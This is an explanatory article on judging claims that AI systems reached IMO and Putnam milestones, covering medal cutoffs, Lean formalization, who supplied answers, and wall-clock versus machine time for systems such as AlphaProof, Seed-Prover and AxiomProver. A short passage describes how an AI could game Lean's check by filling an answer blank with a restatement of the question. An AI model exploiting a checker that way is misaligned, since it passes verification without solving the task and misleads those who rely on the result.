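# Deciding what counts as an AI achievement under compute, time and assistance rules

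## What an AI milestone claim is and what it is judged against

A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has achieved a named feat, such as proving an open conjecture or reaching a gold-medal score at a mathematics olympiad. Usually the developer makes the claim, in a blog post or a social media thread. Most readers don't need to judge it, but someone who runs a prize, has a bet or manages a forecasting question about the feat has to decide whether the result met conditions set in advance, sometimes years before.

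### How a feat becomes a yes or a no

A forecasting question asks whether something will happen by a given date, and people answer it with probabilities. It includes resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine whether the answer is yes or no. A resolver, who may be a person or an organisation, then applies the criteria and declares the outcome.

A prediction market puts a price on the same kind of question. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if the answer turns out to be yes, so a share that costs 12% of the payout implies roughly a 12% chance. Manifold, one such site, runs on play money. Some of its users resolve the questions they wrote themselves, while the company resolves others, among them Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?*

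A bet needs only two people, a stake and a way to settle a disagreement, which may be a named arbiter or just good faith. A prize has a sponsor, who publishes rules, appoints judges and pays the winner.

The answer can also be a number. One Manifold question, *How many points above the gold cutoff will the best 2026 IMO* AI get, asks for the AI's score minus the lowest score that earned a student gold. Its author required that developers finalize the AI before the contest starts and that it take four and a half hours for each set of problems. The author planned to stop trading before the contest and resolve the question 30 days after the closing ceremony. Students' results help determine the gold cutoff, so traders are betting on that year's students as well as the AI.

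### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The contest in that question, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), is a yearly competition for school students that began in Romania in 1959. Each country may send six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, they sit two four-and-a-half-hour papers on consecutive days, with three problems in each. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. A correct answer without a proof does not earn full marks.

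Each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, so a perfect score on the six problems is 42. The host country provides markers called coordinators, who agree each score with the leader of the contestant's team. They use marking schemes that the Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, has approved. Evan Chen, a United States team coach who worked as a coordinator in 2024, says the meetings are friendlier than the standing joke that leaders are defence attorneys and coordinators are prosecutors would suggest.

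The Jury decides which scores earn which medals only after the marking. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations* call for gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, and cap the total at half the contestants unless two thirds of the Jury agree to more. The Jury often agrees to more. It awarded 321 medals among 630 contestants in 2025, and it also exceeded half in 2026, according to *IMO medal boundaries*, an analysis of how the Jury has set the cutoffs. A gold medal therefore means a place in roughly the top tenth of one year's field, and the score needed for it changes from year to year. The figures below come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

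| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 23 |
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

The score needed for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) changes from year to year. In 1987 it was a perfect 42. In 2026 a British contestant won gold with exactly 29, from four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, but the same score would have earned silver a year earlier. The changing cutoff also affects how AI results are judged. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 in 2024, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. That was one point short of gold that year, but four points above the 2021 cutoff.

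A higher cut-off does not mean a harder medal, either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined Chen's difficulty ratings for the 2025 problems. Five of the six were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50, a level Chen calls brutal. Strong students and the AI systems scored 35 points, all from the five easier problems. Epoch AI concluded that the gold scores revealed little about progress, since earlier systems could already solve problems of that difficulty. If a question requires only "gold", the difficulty of meeting it depends on the problems the Jury sets that year.

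### Four technical terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a sequence of words. Developers then train it further, often by rewarding correct results, so that it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Given an olympiad problem as printed, it can write a proof in ordinary prose, but the proof may be wrong. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that she would never trust a language model for a proof she could not verify herself.

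A proof assistant is software that checks mechanically whether a formal proof is correct. The best known in this field is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft in 2013. Lean cannot read prose, so somebody must first translate the problem into a language it can check, a step called formalization. The proof must be in that language too. Riehl explains that a mathematician then needs to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement, because the program checks every step of the argument. The IMO Grand Challenge, an early plan to win olympiad gold, relied on Lean. When Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* described the project in 2020, Lean's library still lacked some of the concepts that olympiad problems use, and de Moura expected that it would "probably get a zero". Later systems combined a trained model that proposes formal proofs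 with Lean, which rejects the bad ones.

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a problem, as opposed to training the model. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in July 2025 that the company's o1 model had thought for seconds and that its new olympiad model thought for hours. A developer can also run many copies in parallel. This multiplies the computation and the cost but may hardly change the wall-clock time, which is the time between giving the system a problem and receiving its answer.

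A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools and memory, and combines or checks its outputs. MathArena, a group that tests models on fresh competition problems, used a fairly simple scaffold on the 2025 olympiad. For each answer, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs, judged them against each other in a knockout bracket, and submitted the winner. Epoch AI estimates the extra test-time compute at ten to a hundred times that of a single try, and reports MathArena's impression that the scores rose significantly. According to Epoch AI, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, also claimed a full gold-medal performance from Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro with a scaffold and no extra training, but nobody had independently verified that result.

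### The conditions a question can set

A question about an AI achievement can set conditions on nine things. The table's middle column gives the IMO's rule for a student, and the right-hand column shows what that rule leaves undecided when the contestant is an AI.

| Condition | IMO rule for a student | Open for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the form in which the problem arrives | Up to three languages, in translations that the Jury approves | Does a version in Lean count as a translation? |
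| Time | Four and a half hours for each paper of three problems | Does the limit cover one computer or thousands at once? |
| Compute | Writing and drawing instruments only | How much hardware may the system use, and at what cost? |
| Attempts | One score per contestant per problem | Are 32 drafts rough work, or 32 contestants? |
| Human help | Independent work, with no contact with the team leader until the second paper ends | What may engineers do during the run? |
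| Unit of credit: who or what achieved the feat | The individual student | The model, the scaffold or the company? |
| Generality: whether the system must also do other things | Limits on age and schooling only | Does a system that does nothing but olympiad problems qualify? |
| Grading | Coordinators and team leaders, with the Jury's marking schemes | Who marks a script that no country submitted? |
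| Availability | None | Does an unreleased system qualify? |

The person who drafts a question may state a condition explicitly, such as the requirement that developers finalize the AI before the contest. Without this requirement, a developer who has seen the problems could adjust the system to suit them. When a condition is explicit, the resolver has wording to apply, even if it turns out to be vague.

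A question can also take a condition from a source it names. The word "gold" refers to the Jury's cut-off without stating a number, and Manifold directs its resolver to the official IMO website for the 2026 figure. This saves the drafter work and usually prevents disputes. However, the source can change after people have placed their bets (the Jury may amend the General Regulations for future olympiads), and some of its conditions may make no sense for a machine. OpenAI described its July 2025 test as following "the same rules as human contestants", which, taken literally, would include the rule against computers.

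In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, one commenter pointed out that many forecasts of an olympiad gold had never distinguished systems built around formal proof from systems without it. Forecasters had been assigning probabilities to the same sentence with quite different systems in mind. Failing to rule something out does not amount to permitting it, since the drafter may not have imagined the case. The resolver then has to supply a rule that no trader saw in advance.

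In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with models that the public could not yet use. These results could satisfy a question about any AI system but fail one about a publicly available model.

### Why rules for people leave gaps

The IMO's organisers try to prevent any student from gaining an advantage over the others. They ban books, tables, calculators and communication devices, and they generally refuse extra time or a separate room, even when a contestant requests it for special needs, if other contestants could benefit from the same arrangement. Computers appear in the clauses on the contest only as forbidden equipment.

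These rules rely on facts about people that nobody had to write down. A student cannot make copies of their brain, so a limit of four and a half hours also limits how much thinking goes into a paper. A ban on books restricts a student to what one person can remember, but it restricts a language model trained on a library far less. The marking also depends on arrangements made for students. In a June 2025 discussion of how to compare AI and human scores, on a forum for Lean users (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Joseph Myers assumed that a proper comparison needs the same marking schemes. The IMO does not publish them, so he thought developers should already have been asking the organisers for coordinators to mark their AIs' scripts.

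Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, made the general argument in a Mastodon thread in July 2025. He argued that the capability of current AI can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance the tool gets, and with how its owners report the results, although people talk as if a task is either within its reach or not. The olympiad measures what students can do alone with pen and paper in a fixed time. Tao listed seven ways a team leader could change that format and asked how they would affect the difficulty.

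The leader might give the students several days per problem, or put them in an expensive machine that makes months pass for them during the four and a half hours. The leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form before the exam, or allow calculators, textbooks, proof assistants and internet searches. All six students might work on one problem together and tell each other which approaches fail. The leader might steer them towards promising approaches and away from hopeless ones. The leader might collect solutions from all six and submit only the best. If none is good enough, the leader might withdraw the team without telling anyone it had taken part.

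In every version the students still produce the mathematics. But Tao argued that a team that might not reliably reach bronze under standard conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the competitors had chosen their own test conditions. He also said he would not comment on self-reported results whose method had not been disclosed in advance. A year earlier, in 2024, he had called DeepMind's olympiad systems "not directly comparable" with NuminaMath, which had won a prize for AI on easier competition problems with numerical answers. DeepMind's systems needed a lot of computation per problem and human help with formalization, while NuminaMath ran without human help on a tiny fraction of the resources.

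*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections as valid but argues that they don't change much. Nearly any high-school student given all of these advantages except proof assistants, internet searches and very strong hints would, according to the post, still almost always score zero. AI systems can also run many copies in parallel in real use, so it seems fair to count results obtained that way. On this view, the test conditions matter mainly for comparing models of fairly similar ability.

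That is a reasonable answer for a reader who wants to know how far AI has come, but it helps a resolver much less because a medal cut-off falls inside such a narrow band. One extra solution can be worth seven points, and any of Tao's seven changes could lift a system over the cut-off.

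## Checking whether humans translated the problem for the machine

One of the changes on Tao's list was a team leader rewriting the questions in a more convenient form before the exam. Something similar happened in July 2024, when Google DeepMind tried two systems on that year's six olympiad problems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, while AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry problems written in a separate formal language. Neither could work from the exam paper the students saw, so people first translated the problems by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

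AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, marked the work. They gave each of the four solutions full marks, for a total score of 28, one point short of gold. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold.

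DeepMind described the result as silver-medallist level. It later published AlphaProof's method in Nature, in a paper by Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta, Laurent Sartran and colleagues. Nature Asia (2025) made the same comparison when announcing the paper, and added that the authors acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. DeepMind disclosed the hand translation in its original post, so a resolver only has to decide whether it matters, which depends on how much the translator contributed.

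### One problem, put into Lean

The first problem of 2024 asks for all real numbers α with the following property: for every positive whole number n, if α, 2α, 3α, …, nα are each rounded down to an integer and added, the total is a multiple of n. For example, 2 works because 2 + 4 + … + 2n equals n(n + 1), but 1 fails at n = 2, where the total is 3. The answer is the even integers.

The translator starts by declaring α a real number, which involves little choice. "Every positive integer n" can be translated in two ways. Lean's natural numbers begin at zero, so the translator can either use them and add the condition that n is greater than zero, or use a separate type that contains only the positive ones. The first version suits a solver that relies on Mathlib, Lean's main library, where most results concern the ordinary natural numbers. With the second, the solver doesn't have to carry the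 condition through the proof. Forgetting the condition would be harmless in this problem, because for n = 0 the sum has no terms and so equals zero, which Lean counts as a multiple of zero.

In the sum, the counter that runs from 1 to n is a whole number and α is real, so the statement must convert the counter to a real number before multiplying it by α. A Lean proof has to deal with this conversion, which a student never writes down.

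A translator could change the problem by choosing the wrong rounding function. Mathlib has one function that rounds a real number down to an integer and another that rounds it down to a natural number, and the second returns zero for every negative input. Suppose the translator picks the second one, perhaps to keep n and the total in the same type. For any negative α, every term is then zero, so the sum is zero, which is a multiple of every n. Every negative number therefore has the required property. Lean would accept a proof that the solutions are all the negative numbers together with 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the proof would be valid, but for a different problem from the one in the exam.

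Finally, the translator has to deal with the words "determine all". A theorem must assert something, so the translator writes that the set of numbers with the property equals some other set. The statement then looks roughly like this:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
  {a : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
    (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * a⌋} = _
```

The vertical bar before the sum means "divides", `Finset.Icc 1 n` stands for the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the half-brackets round down to an integer. The underscore at the end is a blank for the answer.

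Other problems give the translator more freedom. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of past olympiad problems in Lean, includes notes on choosing between equivalent ways to state a problem. If a problem concerns twelve users, the translator can describe an unspecified collection with twelve members or number the users from 0 to 11. According to Google's notes, numbering is shorter and the unspecified collection is a little closer to the prose. The benchmark uses both. Numbering also gives the solver an ordering of the users, which the original problem may not have mentioned. The ordering doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it can change how easily a program finds a proof.

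### Who supplied the answer

The blank at the end of that statement causes most of the disputes. Many olympiad problems ask for a number, a set or a function, which a student has to find before proving that it is right. A proof assistant can check only a definite claim, so a person or a machine has to propose an answer before the proof can be finished. If a person writes the correct answer into the statement, the machine only has to prove it. Lean users call this "easy mode" and the version with a blank "hard mode".

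This affects a large share of olympiad problems. All three problems that AlphaProof solved in 2024 were of this kind, and Myers (2025) pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems in 2025 were too.

Readers can't tell from the finished proof which mode the developer used. DeepMind published its Lean files with the answers in the theorem statements, which puzzled readers. On the forum for Lean users, AaronHu (2024), in *The set of all even numbers*, asked whether the AI or a human had supplied the even integers in the first problem. DeepMind's Eric Wieser (2024) had already confirmed in another discussion, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, that AlphaProof received a statement with a blank, much like the one above. The team had also added a safeguard to stop the program from filling the blank with something that would change the type of the equation. He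 later explained that crude text substitution would have allowed the program to insert Lean's name for the integers as a type, producing a statement that nobody could prove or disprove.

Google DeepMind says AlphaProof generates candidate answers and then tries to prove or disprove each one. The acknowledgements credit two researchers with leading the work on "informal systems such as final answer determination", so the candidates came from a separate component that did not work in Lean. A participant in Wieser's thread relayed Gowers's account that the program produced many candidates and eliminated a lot of them with easy counterexamples. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was satisfied that this was hard mode and wrote that he would otherwise have harshly criticized the claim.

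The two companies that reported Lean results for the 2025 olympiad both relied on people to translate the problems. In *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic, a company that builds theorem-proving software, reports that its team translated each problem by hand and that a language model with basic mathematical programming tools produced the candidate answers. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that human experts translated the problems for ByteDance after the company's own language model, Seed1.6-Thinking, had produced initial candidates. Both companies report solving five of the six problems, although ByteDance finished one proof after the deadline.

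| System | Olympiad | Who translated the problems | Where candidate answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 2024 | People, whom DeepMind's post does not name | The system, which tried to prove or disprove each candidate |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | Human experts | Seed1.6-Thinking, before translation |
| Aristotle | 2025 | Harmonic's team | A language model with programming tools |

None of the three developers reports that a person supplied an answer. Under ByteDance's order of work, however, an expert who translated a problem after seeing a candidate answer could have noticed that the answer was wrong. ByteDance does not explain what its experts would have done in that case. If they had asked the model for another answer, they would have been selecting among its outputs.

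Some supplied answers give away much more than others. In the second problem of 2024, the only solution is the pair (1, 1), which any solver would try early on. The fifth problem asks how many attempts a snail needs to be certain of crossing a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, where monsters are hidden in all but the first and last rows. The answer is three, which hardly anyone would guess at first sight. A translator who wrote "three" into the statement would give the solver a strong hint about the method.

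Leaving the blank empty creates another problem, because an AI could fill it by copying in the question. The Lean developer Mario Carneiro asked in AaronHu's thread what would stop this. If a problem asks for all numbers with some property, the AI could answer "the numbers with that property", and Lean would confirm the answer in a single step. Wieser replied by asking what stops a human contestant from doing the same. A human marker would give that answer no credit, but Lean has no way to distinguish a useful answer from a useless one.

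So a person, or at least some further check, has to assess the answer. Myers thought the first problem of 2024 illustrated the difficulty well, because there are several reasonable ways to write the even integers. For the second, fifth and sixth problems, he thought a judge could fairly require a fully simplified answer. Jason Rute, another participant, suggested that a language model could screen answers if it had examples of good and bad ones. *Compfiles*, a public catalogue of competition problems in Lean, takes a simpler approach. Its checker verifies the proof, then prints the proposed answer for a human to judge. For the second problem of 2022, it prints the function that takes x to 1/x.

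### Is translation part of the solving?

Some people regard the translation as clerical work. The olympiad already gives students the problems in dozens of languages, and nobody credits the translators with solving them. The designers of the IMO Grand Challenge took this view from the start. *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL* (2020) recounts that they proposed a "formal-to-formal" contest, in which the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof that Lean can check, to remove ambiguity about the scoring. A developer that gives its system a Lean statement is following a format that was proposed years before any system could do well at it.

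Lean can also make a problem harder. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* reports that some of the most challenging problems its system solved in one test collection were fairly straightforward in ordinary language. They were hard because routine facts about the roots of equations were difficult to express in Lean. A developer who chooses formal input accepts this difficulty in return for certainty about the proof.

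The comparison with official translations is imperfect, because everyone who sits the olympiad in a given language gets the same Jury-approved version, while a developer can use a Lean version that nobody outside the company has approved. Myers makes this point in his notes in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* and warns that results may be biased if each entrant prepares its own statements. In *Suggested formalization conventions*, Myers (2025) had proposed in January that all entrants use one Lean version, and in July he posted his own version of the new problems. He wrote that developers who reported Lean results without a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". He made an exception for systems that use Lean only internally and both read and write ordinary language. Harmonic and ByteDance each describe their own translation, and neither mentions a shared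 version.

Official translation also puts a problem in front of rival team leaders, who have every reason to find mistakes, whereas a company that translates a problem for its own system has no such readers. *A story with nondegeneracy conditions* (Myers, 2025) describes an example from the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. The planned wording of a geometry problem lacked several conditions, including one that a certain triangle must be acute. While the translations were being prepared, a team leader noticed that the statement did not work if the triangle had a right angle at one of two corners. The organisers added the conditions before the exam.

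Problems like the one about the snail support the view that translation is part of solving. A student has to work out what it means for a strategy to guarantee success, which earns no marks but is necessary to earn any. To express this in Lean, a translator must define an attempt, what the snail learns from it, and a strategy for choosing the next attempt from what the snail has learned so far. One of the Lean experts who annotated DeepMind's proofs said in Wieser's thread that people find combinatorics problems very hard to formalize.

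A translator can also help the machine by accident. Before the 2024 contest, Myers wrote Lean versions of all the non-geometry problems on the shortlist, from which the Jury picks the contest problems, and wrote full Lean solutions to a few. He found that his statements looked different when he had also written a solution. While working on the proof, he had often given a condition its own name and definition to make it easier to state lemmas (intermediate results) about it. A translator who knows the proof may therefore break up the problem in a way that follows the solution.

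Defenders of the clerical view can reply that all of this is open to inspection. A formal statement is usually a few lines long, and anyone who knows Lean can compare it with the printed problem and with a public version such as Myers's. Conventions published before the contest would leave a translator little room to tailor a statement to one system. This reply is good only if the developer publishes the statements.

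The view that translation is clerical work is convincing for the first problem of 2024, because most people fluent in Lean would write nearly the same line and leave the answer blank for the machine to find. It is less convincing for the snail problem, where the translator must turn a story into a precise mathematical object before the machine begins. AlphaProof solved neither of the 2024 combinatorics problems, so its 28 points did not depend on the most demanding translations. However routine the translation was, a question that requires the AI to start from the same text as the students would still resolve no on the 2024 result.

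### When the machine does the translating

Google DeepMind adapted its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements for AlphaProof's training, but it relied on people to translate the six contest problems. Mistranslations matter much less in training because the system can still practise on the resulting statements, whereas proving a mistranslated contest problem does not solve the original. Buzzard said that July that he was not convinced anyone had solved automatic formalization, even in a weak sense.

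Harmonic divided the work in the same way a year later. It had too many training problems for people to translate, so the team built a system that drafts a formal statement, judges it using feedback from Lean, and corrects it. Aristotle also translates while it works on a problem. It writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks the proof into short lemmas, and translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. It then uses Lean's error messages to correct these statements. If the main theorem is still unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved, writes new ones and tries again.

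*Aristotle* acknowledges that some of these lemma statements typically still contain errors after the corrections. It gives no error rate for them, and DeepMind's 2024 post gives none for Gemini's translations. Errors in the lemmas do little harm here, because Lean checks the whole proof against the main theorem and a badly stated lemma simply fails to help. This check would not catch an error in the statement of the main theorem itself. Harmonic's staff wrote that statement by hand for each problem, which they describe as the only human formalization step in the evaluation. So in 2025, both Harmonic and ByteDance still used people for the few statements on which the whole result depended.

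Lean can't do this check because it has nothing to compare the statement with. It rejects a statement that breaks its grammar or mixes incompatible types, but it accepts the version of the first problem with the wrong rounding function.

People make such mistakes too. Tao has written a Lean version of his real analysis textbook, and the Harmonic team ran Aristotle on a few chapters. Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each. It proved all the other exercises it received, and in two of them it didn't need one of the stated assumptions. Myers warned in Wieser's thread that a formal statement without a solution has a significant chance of containing a mistake that writing a solution would have revealed. Even the English text can be unreliable. Google took much of the wording in its benchmark from copies of the official problems, and notes that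 these copies frequently contradict each other.

Translation errors that make a theorem easier are harder to catch than those that make it false. The system will fail to prove a false theorem, or may even disprove it, and somebody will probably look into the reason. If the error makes the theorem easier, the system produces a valid proof and nothing seems wrong. Problems that ask for a value offer some protection, since a judge can compare the machine's answer with the official one. With the faulty rounding function, the extra negative numbers would reveal the error at once. A problem that only asks for a proof has no answer to compare, so somebody has to read the statement itself.

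Translation can also cause problems when a system presents its result. Some systems translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean, prove it there and present a proof in prose. Lean checks the formal proof, but not whether the prose makes the same argument. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a work on this subject, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. According to its subtitle, Lean's approval of an automatic formalization does not guarantee a correct proof in natural language.

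A developer can avoid translation by having the system work in ordinary language instead of Lean. DeepMind also tested a Gemini-based system this way on the 2024 problems, but reported only that the results "showed great promise" and gave no score. In 2025, the gold-level systems of OpenAI and DeepMind worked in ordinary language throughout. Judges of those results have no translation to check, but human markers must read the proofs. The Harmonic team argues that checking a complicated proof in prose can be almost as hard for a person as writing one.

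### What a judge should ask for

When a claim involves Lean or another formal language, the judge should ask for the formal statements exactly as the system received them. The finished proofs aren't enough, as the confusion over DeepMind's even integers showed. Harmonic has published Lean statements and proofs for the five problems it solved, so outsiders can compare the statements with the official wording. An expert can do this much faster than following the proofs.

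The judge also needs to know whether an employee, an outside expert, the contest's organisers or a program wrote each statement. If a program wrote it, the judge should find out whether a person reviewed the drafts and chose among them. An independent author is preferable, as is a version that several competitors shared.

The date of each statement matters because a translator who has seen a solution may build part of it into the definitions. A developer might also reword a statement after the system has failed on it. A file with a public timestamp from before the run would rule out both. Without one, the judge should ask for every version the system received and how it did on each.

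For any problem that asks for a value, the judge should check whether the statement contained the answer. If the statement left the answer blank, the developer should be able to explain what filled it in, and a person should confirm that the result is a proper answer rather than a restatement of the question. If a language model proposed several candidates, the judge should ask whether Lean or a person eliminated the wrong ones. If a person typed in the correct answer, the system has proved a result it was given, and a question about whether an AI can solve the problem should not resolve yes.

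## Checking the time limit

Google DeepMind's 2024 systems also ran for much longer than the exam lasts. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version, but Google DeepMind reported that the other solutions took up to three days. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reported that some took more than 60 hours. If a question imposes the students' time limit, the resolver has to discard every late solution. Discarding one leaves 21 points, one short of silver that year.

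Three days exceeds the 4.5-hour limit by any method of counting. Later claims are harder to judge because developers who say "within 4.5 hours" may be measuring different things.

### Four kinds of time

Wall-clock time is the time a stopwatch would show, and it is the only kind the olympiad limits. Machine time is the total running time of all copies of a model. If a developer runs 32 copies for 4.5 hours, the wall-clock time is 4.5 hours and the machine time is 32 × 4.5 = 144 hours. Because one copy may need several chips, developers often count chip time instead. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance's paper on the successor to Seed-Prover, puts AlphaProof's computation on a collection of university competition problems at about 500 days per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. That total could mean one chip running for 500 days or 1,000 chips running for half a day.

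Students have 4.5 hours per session for three problems, an average of 1.5 hours each, as the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out after the 2025 results. A student who spends three hours on the third problem has 90 minutes left for the other two. A developer can start all three at once and give each the full 4.5 hours. With 32 copies working on every problem, one session takes 432 machine-hours and the whole exam takes 864, even though each session still lasts 4.5 hours.

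Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need for a task, regardless of how long the AI takes. The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research* describes a 2026 case in which the model extended results by the mathematician Rajagopal. He wrote that he would have been proud to find its key idea after a week or two of thought, and that ChatGPT found and proved it in under an hour. If a question asks whether an AI can complete "a task lasting a week", this result might count if the drafter meant human-equivalent time, but not if the drafter meant the AI's running time.

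### How long the olympiad systems took

In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), DeepMind claimed that its new model wrote all its proofs within the 4.5-hour limit. The model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them, so the figure must be wall-clock time. The announcement doesn't give the number of parallel attempts, so outsiders can't work out the machine time. DeepMind said it had also given this version "more thinking time", according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI claimed that it followed the students' rules, which implies the same 4.5-hour sessions.

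ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that its Seed-Prover system earned 30 points from the IMO's markers after three days, a silver-medal score. It received full marks on Problems 2 to 5 and two points for a partial solution to Problem 1. The search continued past the 18 July submission deadline and eventually produced a complete proof of Problem 1. Full marks for that proof would have raised the total to 35, the gold cut-off, but ByteDance Seed notes that the IMO did not score it.

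Even the 30 points were not all earned within the students' time limit. Seed-Prover solved the geometry problem in two seconds, once a person had formulated it, but needed three days for Problem 3. Without that problem the score is 23, a bronze. The delay came from how the system works on hard problems. According to *Seed-Prover*, the system's most thorough setting starts with about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. Over several days it collects thousands of proved facts, then selects a few hundred to help with the main proof. The lightest setting finishes in one or two hours.

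In December 2025, ByteDance reported that on the same olympiad the new version took 16.5 hours for Problem 1, about half a minute for Problem 2, five hours for Problem 3, eight for Problem 4 and one for Problem 5. It did not solve Problem 6. The medal these results would earn depends on the time limit. The table assumes seven points for each complete proof and none for anything unfinished.

| Wall-clock limit per problem | Solved in time | Points | Medal at the 2025 cut-offs |
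|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours | Problems 2 and 5 | 14 | None |
| 9 hours | Problems 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 28 | Silver |
| 24 hours | Problems 1 to 5 | 35 | Gold |

Timothy Gowers, who helped mark DeepMind's 2024 solutions, wrote on X that students would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time per problem, but that the times would probably fall as the systems became more efficient. Within a year DeepMind claimed gold inside the students' time limit. But the new model worked in prose instead of Lean, and the five problems it solved were unusually easy.

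ByteDance's results test Gowers's prediction more closely, because both versions of its system used Lean and worked on the same problems. The time taken on Problem 3 fell from three days in July to five hours in December. Part of the speedup came from searching more widely in parallel, which reduces wall-clock time but not necessarily machine time. The new version was also more efficient. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, it solved five problems with about as much computation as the old version's middle setting, while the old version had needed its most thorough setting to solve the same five.

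### AxiomProver on the 2025 Putnam exam

The Putnam competition, for university students in the United States and Canada, has twelve problems in two three-hour sessions on one day. Axiom Math, a company that builds theorem-proving software, ran its AxiomProver system during the exam on 6 December 2025. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) states in its subtitle that AxiomProver solved all the problems, but the post explains that the system had solved eight by 16:00 Pacific time, when the exam ended. It solved the other four, A5, A6, B4 and B6, over the following days. A question about whether AxiomProver solved every problem could resolve yes, but if the question adds "within the exam time", only the first eight count.

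Even the count of eight may be too high under the students' rules. Students hand in their first six answers after three hours and can't return to them. Axiom counted every problem solved by the end of the day, so a morning problem that the system solved in the afternoon would be included.

*AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math's list of proofs, gives a running time for each problem, but these times don't show which proofs met the time limit. A2 is listed at 185 minutes, slightly longer than a session. B1 and B5 are listed at 270 and 354 minutes, yet the company says it solved both before 16:00, having received the second set of problems only after the 180-minute afternoon session had begun. These two figures therefore can't be wall-clock times from receipt to answer. They may add up the work of several agents running at once, but the list doesn't define them. B4 is listed at only 112 minutes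 but was solved after the exam, perhaps because a late attempt succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

For A6, the list gives 259 minutes and Axiom's post gives five hours. The difference wouldn't change a ruling, but it suggests that the published times are too imprecise to decide a close case. To apply the session limits, a resolver needs to know when the system finished each proof.

ByteDance later reported that Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved eleven of the same twelve problems "within 9 hours". The individual times add up to 36 hours, so nine hours is the time for the slowest problem. Six of the solutions took three hours or less, so a three-hour limit would have given a score of six instead of eleven. Neither score is directly comparable with AxiomProver's eight, which counts problems solved by a particular time of day.

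### Ruling on Deedy Das's runs

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran four AI systems on the problems of the July 2026 olympiad. According to NDTV, he said that all four scored 42 out of 42. Press reports give times for three of them: 2.5 hours for Claude Fable 5, 3.8 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.4 hours for Kimi K3, including 491 minutes on Problem 3. If a question asks whether each of these models achieved a perfect score within the students' time limit, the resolver would have to check the marking separately, because Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that AI agents based on Claude marked the solutions.

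On these figures, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol meet the time limit. Each finished all six problems in less than the 4.5 hours that students get for three, so the result doesn't depend on how it split its time between the two papers or whether it worked on the problems one after another.

Kimi K3 doesn't meet the time limit. It took 491 minutes on Problem 3, nearly twice the 270 minutes students get for the whole first paper, which includes that problem. This figure alone is enough for the resolver to rule.

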